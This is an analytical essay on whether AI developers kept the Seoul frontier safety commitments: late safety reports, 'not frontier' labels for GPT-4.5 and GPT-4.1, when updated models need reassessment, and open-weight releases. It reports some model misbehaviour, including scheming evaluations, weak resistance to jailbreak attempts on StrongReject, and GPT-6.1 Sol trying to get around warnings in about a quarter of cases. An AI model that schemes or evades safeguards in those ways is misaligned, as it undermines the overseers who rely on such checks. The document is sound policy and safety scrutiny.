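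The objector was right that the wording sets no date, so nobody can name the day on which Google broke its word. But a promise without a deadline usually has to be kept within a reasonable time, and what is reasonable depends on what the information is for. People need to know a model's limitations and unsuitable uses when they start using it. Google said it had already run its safety tests, so it did not need three weeks to find out what to report. The delay went against the item's purpose, although it is hard to call it a clear breach.

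Under Doshi's explanation, the card would have been due only at the production launch, on a date Google chose. Google published it well before the stable version in June, earlier than its own rule required. Google also said it would publish a full safety report only once per "model family", which raises a separate question about updated versions.

Critics had a stronger case under the 2023 White House commitments than under the Seoul ones. In the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish reports, including its safety evaluations, for "all new significant model public releases" within scope. The words "public releases" leave little room to dispute whether an experimental release counts, and Nolan and Kahn thought the model was almost certainly in scope. However, the companies set no deadline for publishing the reports.

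A few weeks' delay matters more when new models come out quickly. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a rate of about one a month. Flash models are the smaller Gemini models, and some of them may not be frontier AI. But at that rate, if Google took 34 days to publish the results of its most important tests on one model, the next model could be out before those results were public.

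### Deep Research and Grok 4

OpenAI, another signatory, also published late, but without relying on an experimental label. It launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025. TIME reports that OpenAI published the tool's safety report 22 days later, as long as Google took to publish its first card. OpenAI said in its defence that it had done "rigorous safety testing". If true, this is a good answer under promise I, but it does not explain the delay. OpenAI had at least given the newsletter Transformer some information about its testing on request, while Google had not replied by the time the newsletter went out.

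If Deep Research was frontier AI, OpenAI had the same duties as Google. The two companies' equal delays suggest that the lack of a deadline for publishing reports is a bigger problem than the word "experimental". Even if every signatory accepted the parliamentarians' definition of deployment, a company could still release a model and publish its report three weeks later.

xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and TIME reported on 29 August that it had yet to publish any safety report, which means a delay of at least four weeks. xAI may have assessed the model privately before releasing it, in which case it kept that part of promise I, but without a report the public had little way of knowing. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other apparent violations too and had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

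## Can a company exempt a new model by saying it is not frontier?

In early 2025 OpenAI described GPT-4.5 and then GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model", whereas Google never argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak for the Commitments. Such a statement can't remove a model from the Commitments, but it can exempt the model in practice because there is no arbiter to reject it. The reasons OpenAI gave are rather different from the criteria in the Seoul definition.

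### GPT-4.5 and the deleted line

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" on 27 February 2025 and published a system card the same day. In the first version of the card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model. Its first reason was that GPT-4.5 had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Its second was that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most of OpenAI's tests for severe risks.

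OpenAI deleted the line within hours. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the reasons were unclear. The line is also missing from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, a summary page on the company's website. OpenAI may have decided that the claim was wrong, or only that it was unflattering to publish on launch day. The deletion is therefore not an admission that GPT-4.5 was frontier AI, and the original line is poor evidence of OpenAI's settled view.

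The "not frontier" label made little difference to how OpenAI tested GPT-4.5. OpenAI ran automated tests for severe risks throughout training and again on the finished model. Its Safety Advisory Group then rated the model medium risk for CBRN weapons and persuasion, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which was enough for a medium CBRN rating. Given 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, it solved 53 per cent of those at high-school level, 16 per cent at college level and 2 per cent at professional level.

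OpenAI also named two outside testers in the card. Apollo Research judged the risk of scheming to be lower than for o1. METR had access to an earlier version of the model for seven days and estimated that it could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability.

Even if GPT-4.5 was frontier AI, OpenAI did most of what the Commitments required. It assessed the model before release, reported on it the same day and explained what outsiders had done. It saved effort on red-teaming by reusing difficult tests from earlier models instead of asking people to attack the new one directly. OpenAI's stated reason was that models still did badly on those tests, which is unrelated to whether GPT-4.5 was at the frontier.

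### GPT-4.1 and the missing report

OpenAI used the same label as a reason to publish less about GPT-4.1. It released the model and two smaller versions, mini and nano, through its API on 14 April 2025 without a system card. According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not frontier because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

Those two models, which supposedly put GPT-4.1 behind the frontier, came out on 16 April, after GPT-4.1 was released. The timing matters less than it seems because the Seoul footnote doesn't limit the comparison to released models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, was also well ahead of GPT-4.1 on several tests.

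On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini for all users. Some AI researchers had criticised the missing report, and Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the company's approach on X. He wrote that GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities and no new ways for people to interact with it, and that it "doesn't surpass o3" (McKay, *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*). A modality is a type of input or output, such as text or sound. Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model* quotes his conclusion that the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models".

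Heidecke also said that GPT-4.1 performed "at parity with GPT-4o" on OpenAI's standard safety tests. OpenAI published some results at the same time on its new Safety Evaluations Hub. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) lists GPT-4.1's scores as 0.99 for refusing harmful requests but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. In the GPT-4.5 card in February, OpenAI had reported StrongReject scores of 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for o1. These scores suggest that GPT-4.1 was noticeably worse than GPT-4o at resisting such attempts, though OpenAI may have changed the test or GPT-4o itself since February. Developers would still have wanted a result like this when they started building products on GPT-4.1 a month earlier. None of the scores eWeek lists is from a test for severe risks.

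### OpenAI's reasons and the Seoul definition

OpenAI cited its own policy and its other models, not the Seoul Commitments, to explain why the two models were not frontier. The GPT-4.5 line was in the part of the card about the Preparedness Framework, and Nolan, not OpenAI, connected the GPT-4.1 argument to the Seoul promises. OpenAI therefore never formally claimed that the Commitments excluded either model. The table shows how well its reasons would support such a claim.

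| OpenAI's reason | Model | Under the Seoul footnote |
|---|---|---|
| No "net-new frontier capabilities" | GPT-4.5 | A model can qualify without doing anything new |
| Worse than o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most severe-risk tests | GPT-4.5 | Relevant, but the comparison is with the most advanced models from any company, on capabilities in general |
| No new modalities or ways of interacting | GPT-4.1 | Irrelevant |
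| "doesn't surpass o3" | GPT-4.1 | A model only has to match the most advanced ones |

A novelty test departs furthest from the text of the Commitments. If OpenAI released a second model exactly as capable as o3, it would add no new capabilities, but it would still be frontier AI because it would match one of the most advanced models in the world. A novelty test would cover only the first model to reach each capability level and exempt every later one, even if it had weaker safeguards or many more users.

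Comparing a model with the company's own best is more useful, at least for ruling a model out. If GPT-4.1 is clearly worse than o3, it is also clearly worse than the best model in the world. A leading company can therefore use its flagship to show that a lesser model falls outside the narrow reading, which covers only models level with the world's best. Saying that a model "doesn't surpass" the flagship is not enough, because that is also true of a model that equals it. The comparison also can't settle the matter on the broad reading, which includes models somewhat below the best.

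Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an essay published around the release, called GPT-4.5 a frontier model and argued that the deleted line was hard to reconcile with the model's size, since the public had never been able to test a larger one. But the signatories did not include size in their definition, and a very large model can be mediocre. The essay itself put GPT-4.5 in the middle of the pack on most coding and technical tests.

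### How the models scored

The next table gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. The scores for the four weaker models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, those for o3 from the technology site Beebom, and those for Gemini from Google's first model card.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, % | SWE-bench Verified, % |
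|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 63.8 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 69.1 |
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 49.3 |
| o1 | 75.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 69.5 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 54.6 |

The companies ran these tests themselves, but not always in the same way. OpenAI, for example, left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they would not run on its computers. Counting those problems as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1 per cent. So differences of two or three points mean little, but most of the gaps that matter here are much larger.

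**o3** qualifies on either reading. It is almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro in science and ahead of it in software.

**GPT-4.5** does not meet the narrow reading if that reading requires a model to lead overall. o1 held first place on Epoch's index from December 2024 until late March 2025, so GPT-4.5 did not take the lead on release. It probably qualifies on the broad reading. It was about six points behind o1 in science and three in software, and it answered 78 per cent of questions correctly on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, compared with 55 per cent for o1. OpenAI had also designed it to be "more general-purpose" than the reasoning models, and breadth is half of the Seoul definition. The case is not overwhelming, because GPT-4.5 was far behind in mathematics and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, was far better at software.

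**GPT-4.1** is clearly not frontier under the narrow reading. At release, it scored almost 18 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro in science and nine points below it in software. OpenAI claimed a record for it on a test of understanding long videos, but that one result doesn't make it level with the leading models overall.

The broad reading is harder to apply to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI called "a leading model for coding". GPT-4.1 beat o1, one of the Preparedness Framework's examples of a frontier model, by nearly 14 points in software, but lost by nine in science and by 26 on a mathematics competition. By April, o1 was no longer the best model to compare it with. GPT-4.1 seems to be on the edge of the definition, and probably just outside it, so OpenAI's conclusion was defensible even though most of its reasons don't match the footnote.

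GPT-4.1 nano is an easier case. It scores almost 12 points below o1 on Epoch's index, so it would fall outside the frontier even with a generous margin.

### Should testing concentrate on new risks?

OpenAI's best defence is that safety work should go where the risk is new. Heidecke made a version of this argument, and the timing supports it. OpenAI's specialists had limited time, and two days after GPT-4.1 the company released two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini. It described their testing as its "most rigorous safety program to date" (OpenAI, 2025). Both models stayed below the High threshold in all three fields of the Preparedness Framework, so the weaker GPT-4.1 was unlikely to reach it.

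This reasoning is sound but limited, and Commitment I allows an assessment that relies partly on a stronger model's results.

But a model that is weaker overall is not necessarily safer. OpenAI rebuilt its safety training data for o3 and o4-mini, adding examples of biological threat and malware requests that the models should refuse. It also developed a monitor that flagged about 99 per cent of the dangerous conversations in a trial on biological risks. Heidecke said GPT-4.1 built on the safety work for GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 lacked the newer protections, an attacker might have got more help from it than from the more capable o3.

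The critics' objection was mainly about publication, which the argument from new risks answers less well. A company with good reason to think a model adds no risk can say so in a page, with supporting test results. This would take little time from more urgent work. OpenAI had done far more than this for GPT-4.5 seven weeks earlier, even though it initially said that model was not frontier. Without such a page, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 for severe risks and found nothing, relied on its results for other models, or done neither.

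Even if the Commitments covered GPT-4.1, it is harder to say that OpenAI broke their item on reporting capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. On release day, OpenAI published a long list of benchmark results, including many where GPT-4.1 scored below o1 or o3-mini. It also warned that the model could take instructions too literally, and recommended GPT-4.1 nano for simple jobs such as sorting text into categories. These disclosures cover much of the item. The missing safety results, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, fall more under promise VII.

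### Small models near the frontier

GPT-4.1 was a mid-range model, some way behind the leading models. Since then, companies have released smaller and cheaper models that are much closer to the leading ones, so it matters more whether a company can exempt a model because it is not the company's flagship. OpenAI did not exempt o4-mini on those grounds in April 2025. It ran the same severe-risk tests on o4-mini as on o3 and reported on both in one system card.

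Low cost can itself add to the danger, because a user can make more attempts for the same money. Shao reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74 per cent of runs on DeepSWE, a test of changes to existing software. Gemini cost $2.36 per task on average and Opus $11.84, so the price of one attempt with Opus buys five with Gemini. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding at some harmful task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is

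1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 10 per cent, five independent attempts give a 41 per cent chance of at least one success. The real gain is usually smaller, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problem and the user has to recognise a success. Still, a cheap model that is slightly worse than the flagship on each attempt may be more useful to an attacker with a fixed budget, and price is not part of the Seoul definition.

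Comparing a model with its company's own best can give the opposite result for Gemini 3.8 Flash than for GPT-4.1. Google released 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, the fourth Flash model since May, while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Despite its smaller size, 3.8 Flash was Google's best model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests, and it ranked tenth in the world. Google could not have argued, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, that it had a better model on the market. The narrow reading would probably still exclude 3.8 Flash, because nine models ranked above it. On the broad reading, the answer depends on how far behind the leading models a model can be and still be covered.

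There is a good argument for caution with this model whatever its rank, because it matched a leading rival at software work and Google released a cybersecurity version only to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and similar organisations. The releases show how strong a model outside the flagship line can be. However, Shao does not report whether Google published a model card or ran severe-risk tests for any of the four Flash models, so the releases are not evidence that Google exempted such models from its safety process.

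In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, so a small model can need the same category of safeguards as a flagship. When OpenAI made Astra its flagship in September, it moved Sol to the middle of the range. On 22 September, it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card.

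### GPT-6.1 Sol

GPT-6.1 Sol is the hardest model to exempt on the grounds that its developer has a better flagship. OpenAI released it the day after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model "nearly matches" GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work, for a fifth of the price.

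GPT-6.1 Sol equalled Astra on DeepSWE and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on a test of computer use. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* adds that Sol beat Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from Anthropic, on two tests of office work. Astra remained ahead in scientific research. These are OpenAI's own figures, but a company that advertises a model as almost equal to its flagship can hardly deny that the model is close to the frontier. The Commitments cover GPT-6.1 Sol on the broad reading, but whether they cover it on the narrow reading depends on how much measurement error to allow for.

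OpenAI might have exempted GPT-6.1 Sol for the reasons Heidecke gave in 2025. The model does not surpass Astra, and a cheaper version of an existing kind of model need not add a new way of interacting. OpenAI would then have exempted a model about as good at software work as one that it rates Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI could not simply have relied on Astra's safety results for GPT-6.1 Sol either. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3 per cent of safety stress tests for computer use, compared with 2.4 per cent for Astra. It also tried to get around warnings in 23.5 per cent of cases, compared with 17.4 per cent for Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better on both measures than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced, but a cheaper model can still behave worse than a flagship it nearly matches in ability.

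OpenAI published these results with the launch, and its announcement has a section on deploying the model safely. It is not clear whether GPT-6.1 Sol had its own system card or new tests for severe risks. OpenAI did document two later releases below the flagship. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers both the flagship and the cheaper model of the next generation, and includes assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities.

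## When does an updated model need a new assessment?

OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to an earlier model's card, which suggests that it expected part of the earlier assessment to carry over. Companies often have to make this judgement because, after release, they train their models further, correct faults, add tools and adjust how long a model reasons before it answers. In promise I, the signatories committed to assessing a frontier model before deploying "that model or system", but they didn't say when a changed model counts as a different one.

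### Is every version a new model?

One position is that an updated model is a new model, because a model is its weights and further training changes them. The signatories also wrote "or system", so a company that leaves the weights alone but adds a web browser or removes a filter has arguably built a different system. The advantage of this position is that nobody has to judge how large a change is, and an outsider who sees a new version knows that the company owed an assessment.

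Requiring a new assessment for every update would mean a lot of testing. A company that corrected a model's French would have to do the same assessment as one that doubled its model's skill at hacking. Companies would also have to finish an assessment before releasing a fix for a newly discovered way around their safeguards, so people would keep using the less safe version until then. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". The most thorough tests can involve outside experts and laboratory studies, and a company could hardly repeat those every month.

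The other position is that an assessment carries over until the model's capabilities change materially. This has some support from the phrase "across the AI lifecycle" in promise I, since a model with a lifecycle can presumably change and remain the same model. A good assessment also allows for future improvements. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless widely available ways of enhancing it advanced surprisingly fast. Its staff also had to forecast how much the results would rise with further training before the next round of tests. An assessment with that much margin can reasonably cover some later versions.

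The word "materially" is the weakness, because the company decides what it means. The company also can't know whether a model's capabilities have changed without running some tests.

Treating an update as a new model sounds stricter than treating it as the same model, but it would probably free companies from their duties for updates to older models. Suppose a company makes a minor update to a model that was at the frontier eighteen months ago. If the update is a new model, the company should compare it with today's leading models, and it will probably not count as frontier AI. The Commitments would then not apply to the update, although they might still apply to the nearly identical version it replaced. If the update is the same model, it stays covered.

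Promise I requires an assessment before deployment but doesn't specify how long or detailed it must be. The most sensible reading is that a brief comparison with the last fully tested version could be enough for a small update to a covered model. The company would need a full assessment only if the comparison showed a material change or couldn't rule one out. Promise II supports this reading, because a company that monitors how close a model is to a threshold has to notice when an update moves it closer. This approach still requires a rule about which changes are material, and several signatories have written one.

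### Early triggers: compute and the calendar

The early frameworks relied on numerical thresholds. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled. *Effective compute* is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a company adopts an algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result and keeps its computation unchanged, its effective compute doubles.

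Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a higher multiple but was clearer about the starting point, which was the last model to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment if effective compute had grown at least fourfold from that model, judged by automated tests in fields relevant to the risks. It also required one if six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing, although the executive in charge of it could still order some.

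Anthropic wrote that this policy helped satisfy the Seoul Commitments. This is good evidence that at least one signatory did not think it had promised to fully assess every version.

METR quotes two more rules that include time limits. Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every three months for the risk of losing control of them, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It didn't define a sixfold increase, but suggested computation as an indicator. Microsoft ran a preliminary assessment at least every six months to track improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

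| Company and document | Growth that triggers tests | Time limit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta framework, December 2023 | More than 2× effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | At least 4× effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements | Last comprehensively assessed model |
| Naver, as METR quoted it in December 2025 | 6× performance | Three months | Apparently the last evaluation |
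| Microsoft, as METR quoted it in December 2025 | None | Six months | Not stated |

The first two rows are now history. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced these rules with ones that contain no compute multiple.

### Five small updates

The starting point for the comparison can matter more than the size of the multiple. Suppose a company fully assesses a model and then releases five updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the release before it. The fifth update has about 7.6 times (1.5^5) the effective compute of the assessed model.

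| Update | Effective compute, relative to the original | 4×, from the previous version | 4×, from the last full assessment | 2×, from the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 2.25 | No | No | **Yes** |
| 3 | 3.4 | No | No | No |
| 4 | 5.1 | No | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| 5 | 7.6 | No | No | No |

If the company compares each update with the previous version, a fourfold trigger never requires a new assessment, because each step is only 1.5-fold. If it compares each update with the last fully assessed version, the trigger requires one at the fourth update. A twofold trigger requires one at the second update and again at the fourth, because the count restarts after each assessment. Naver's sixfold trigger would require one at the fifth.

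In general, if each update multiplies effective compute by *g*, a trigger of *T* measured from the last full assessment fires at the first whole number *n* that is at least

ln *T* / ln *g*.

For a fourfold trigger and steps of 1.5, this is 3.4, so the trigger fires at the fourth update.

OpenAI's beta framework didn't specify which earlier version to measure changes from. Measured from the previous version, all five updates would have fallen below its twofold trigger. OpenAI probably didn't intend that reading, since it had also promised to catch any non-trivial change, but a company under pressure to release could have adopted it.

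Even a trigger with the right starting point allows some growth without a new assessment. A fourfold rule, for example, doesn't require one for the third update, which has 3.4 times the original's effective compute. As a partial remedy, if a model was just below a dangerous threshold, Anthropic could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until it had stronger protections in place.

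Anthropic's six-month time limit would sometimes have applied before the fourfold compute trigger. With an update every two months, the time limit would have applied at the third update, after six months, and the compute trigger only after eight. With monthly updates, the compute trigger would have applied first, after four months.

### What compute leaves out

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A model can also improve a great deal afterwards, in at least three ways:

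- **Post-training.** A company can train a finished model further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. This can add new abilities for much less computation than pretraining.
- **Tools.** A browser or a code editor extends what the same model can do, as with AutoGPT.
- **Reasoning time.** The same weights can often solve harder problems if the model works through more steps before it answers.

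A release that changes only a model's tools or reasoning time does not change its training compute, so it would not set off any compute-based trigger for a new assessment, even if it made the model much more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic used calendar time to decide when fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolds called for a new assessment, because it had no metric for their effect. But calendar time is a crude measure of progress. The top score on Epoch's index rose at a rate of less than two points per six months in 2023 and early 2024, and eight points per six months in late 2025 and early 2026. By Epoch's rough equivalence, an eight-point rise triples the length of task a model can complete. These rates are for the best models, and a single model may well improve more slowly through updates, but a six-month interval still allows much more change now than it would have in 2023.

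Compute triggers also miss changes to safeguards. An update can make a model easier to misuse without changing its abilities. GPT-4.1 was apparently easier to misuse than GPT-4o, and measuring training compute would not have revealed that. A rule for updates based only on capability therefore does not meet promise V, which also covers safeguards.

### Newer rules without a multiple

The newer rules rely on judgement instead of a number. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, quoted by METR, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first deploys the model externally. It assesses a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which it checks with automated benchmarks, for example at the end of a training run. This is close to the sensible reading of promise I, because the company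 does a quick check first and a full assessment if the check shows a material change.

However, Google DeepMind stops reassessing later versions of a model once it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. After Google deploys a more capable model, the older one may still have millions of users and receive updates. If an update then made the older model much better at hacking, this rule would not require a new assessment. This exception is hard to reconcile with a promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle".

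Amazon's rule, as METR quotes it, is simpler. Amazon re-evaluates a deployed model before any major update that "could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". The word "could" is useful because it means Amazon has to test before it knows whether the model has improved. But a company might argue that giving a model a new tool doesn't change its "underlying" capabilities.

#### Anthropic since July 2026

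Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic has publicly deployed by a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a newly released model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public.

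Anthropic avoids the problem in the worked example by comparing a new model with those it has already analysed, not with the previous version, so a series of small updates will eventually count as a significant increase. But it doesn't define "significantly", so outsiders can't tell which update would require an analysis.

The timetable also leaves a gap. Suppose Anthropic releases an update the day after a report's cut-off date and publishes that report 30 days later. The next report may be another six months away, so the update could be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it. If Anthropic withdrew the update before the next cut-off date, no Risk Report would have to cover it. Anthropic might still have tested the update and described the results in a system card, since the timetable concerns only the publication of Risk Reports.

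#### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, section 3.2

Section 3.2 of version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets the general test for which models the framework covers. OpenAI applies this test to updates as well as new models, so an update is covered if it might plausibly reach a dangerous threshold that no existing Safeguards Report deals with.

Because the threshold is fixed, small updates can't, in principle, add up unnoticed. Suppose the threshold in the worked example were five times the original model's effective compute. The fourth update would need an assessment because it might have reached that level, even though it had only 1.5 times the effective compute of the third.

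The test for an update depends on the model it came from. A footnote to section 3.2 covers updates to models that OpenAI has determined are below the High threshold. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or *quantises* (compresses by storing the weights less precisely) from such an original "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The original itself must have gone through that determination, so on a literal reading, OpenAI can't rely on an unassessed update to exempt the next one.

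If the original model is already rated High, the footnote doesn't apply, but a Safeguards Report probably exists. An update then needs a new assessment if it might reach Critical, or High in another field, or if the report no longer addresses the update's risks. An original model already rated High is now the more common case in biology and cybersecurity, where OpenAI rated even the smallest GPT-5.6 model High.

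OpenAI's rule for incremental updates is partly circular. It covers updates that have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but somebody has to test an update to discover one. OpenAI promises to run its automated severe-risk tests on every *covered* model before deployment. Under a strict reading, it would have to know whether an update was covered before running the tests that could show this. In practice, ordinary benchmarks would give some warning, and OpenAI may well run the severe-risk tests on updates that don't strictly need them.

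The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including some that don't show up in training compute. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. A new tool could therefore require an assessment even if OpenAI hadn't trained the model further.

#### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

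This framework has more detailed rules for updates. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess a model's risks and update its report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting those risks no longer hold. The framework's examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a riskier use of the model, a riskier connection to OpenAI's other systems, and a serious incident.

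OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the update needs more safeguards or a new report. The document doesn't guarantee such a test for any particular update. A quick test of every update would solve the circularity in the Preparedness Framework by showing which ones needed a full assessment.

OpenAI reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids writing a report that will soon be out of date. But a company that releases a stronger model every ten weeks is less than a month from its next release about two-fifths of the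 time, so the exception could apply quite often.

### Did OpenAI drop its tests of fine-tuned models?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, claimed that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework dropped a promise to test fine-tuned models. The two versions largely support his claim, although OpenAI kept a narrower form of the promise.

In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on the base model and on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. For example, it might train a copy of the model for hacking and then test how dangerous that copy was. OpenAI wanted to find the worst case, because tests of a model in its ordinary settings can miss what it could do after further training.

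Version 2 has no general promise of this kind. OpenAI still intends to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, and it promises to test with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request. But it mentions fine-tuning in these tests only as an example of what it would do if it planned to release the weights. If OpenAI keeps a model on its own servers, Version 2 no longer requires it to test a copy specially trained for misuse.

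It would be wrong to conclude from Adler's claim that OpenAI had stopped testing fine-tuned models altogether. OpenAI notes that a version that rarely refuses may need a separate variant of the model, and that variant may be fine-tuned. If OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune a model, this can also count as a change in deployment that requires a new assessment.

OpenAI didn't announce that it had dropped the general promise about fine-tuned versions and the twofold compute trigger. The change log at the end of version 2 lists twelve key changes, but neither removal is among them. The entry on drawing out a model's full abilities describes "more detail" and "a range of techniques". OpenAI introduced the list with "key changes include", so it didn't claim the list was complete. But the list does include one reduction, a lower priority for safety drills, which makes the two omissions more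 noticeable.

The change matters for updates because the worst-case tests provided a safety margin. If OpenAI had trained a copy of a model to be as good at hacking as possible and found it harmless, it could be fairly confident that later versions with modest further training would be harmless too. Testing only something close to the released version gives it less reason to assume that the result will hold for the next one.

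### Shared cards, addenda and release notes

Companies' published documents suggest that they treat many updated versions as the same model. Google used a single model card for the March, May and final versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, revising it along the way. This practice and Google's policy of one full safety report per "model family" both fit the position that an assessment carries over to updated versions. The single card also saves readers from comparing three nearly identical documents.

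A shared card works well only if every result in it is tied to a particular version. Google did this for its benchmarks but not for its tests of dangerous capabilities, and that omission added to the doubts about the March release.

Google also redirected a dated *endpoint*, the name a developer's software uses to request a particular version of a model, to a newer version. Developers who had chosen the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by its date then received the May version without changing anything themselves. For them, the update was a deployment of something different. Independent testers may also think they are repeating an experiment on the same model when redirection has them testing its successor.

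OpenAI usually publishes an addendum to an earlier card, as it did for GPT-5.2 and several of the smaller models in the GPT-6 generation. Readers can see which card the addendum builds on, and the company can report only what has changed. This is probably the best format for the brief comparison that promise I seems to require for a small update.

For some updates to GPT-5.2, however, OpenAI published only release notes, which briefly describe changes users will notice, such as a different tone or fewer mistakes. They are no substitute for a risk assessment. Without an addendum, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI compared the update with the version it had assessed and found no material change, or made no comparison. OpenAI could have kept promise I either way if its earlier assessment was broad enough to cover the update, but only OpenAI would know whether it was.

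In April 2025, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its severe-risk findings "with each frontier model release". Its examples of past reports included GPT-4.5, which it had at first described as not a frontier model, and Deep Research, a tool rather than a new general model. These examples suggest that OpenAI takes a fairly broad view of what deserves a report, but an update announced in release notes may not count as a "model release". OpenAI could settle such cases by adding a sentence to the release notes that names the last fully assessed version and states whether the update has changed the model's results on the severe-risk tests.

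## Are open-weight models covered?

The Commitments make no exception for open-weight models, so they cover an open release whenever the model is frontier AI. On the narrow reading this is rare, because the best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by several months. The broad reading can include the leading open models, and the promises are harder to keep for those. OpenAI can keep updating GPT-5.2 because the model runs on its own servers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control and has to do nearly all the work before release.

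### What "unreleased" implies

The signatories mention weights twice. In AGORA's copy of the text, one of the best practices is to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and promise III gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a safeguard. They would hardly have needed the word "unreleased" if they had expected every company to keep its weights secret. Several of them were already publishing weights, including Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute since 2023, and Meta had released Llama 3 the month before the summit.

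The word limits only a duty to prevent theft, and nobody needs to steal a file that anyone can download. It doesn't put released weights outside the promises altogether, because Promise IV has no such limit. Under Promise IV, a signatory must not deploy a model at all if safeguards can't keep the risk below its thresholds. Publishing the weights makes a model available for use, which is deployment in the ordinary sense.

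The label "experimental" is also less useful to a developer of open-weight models than it was to Google. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after six weeks, but a company that published the weights of a trial version could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

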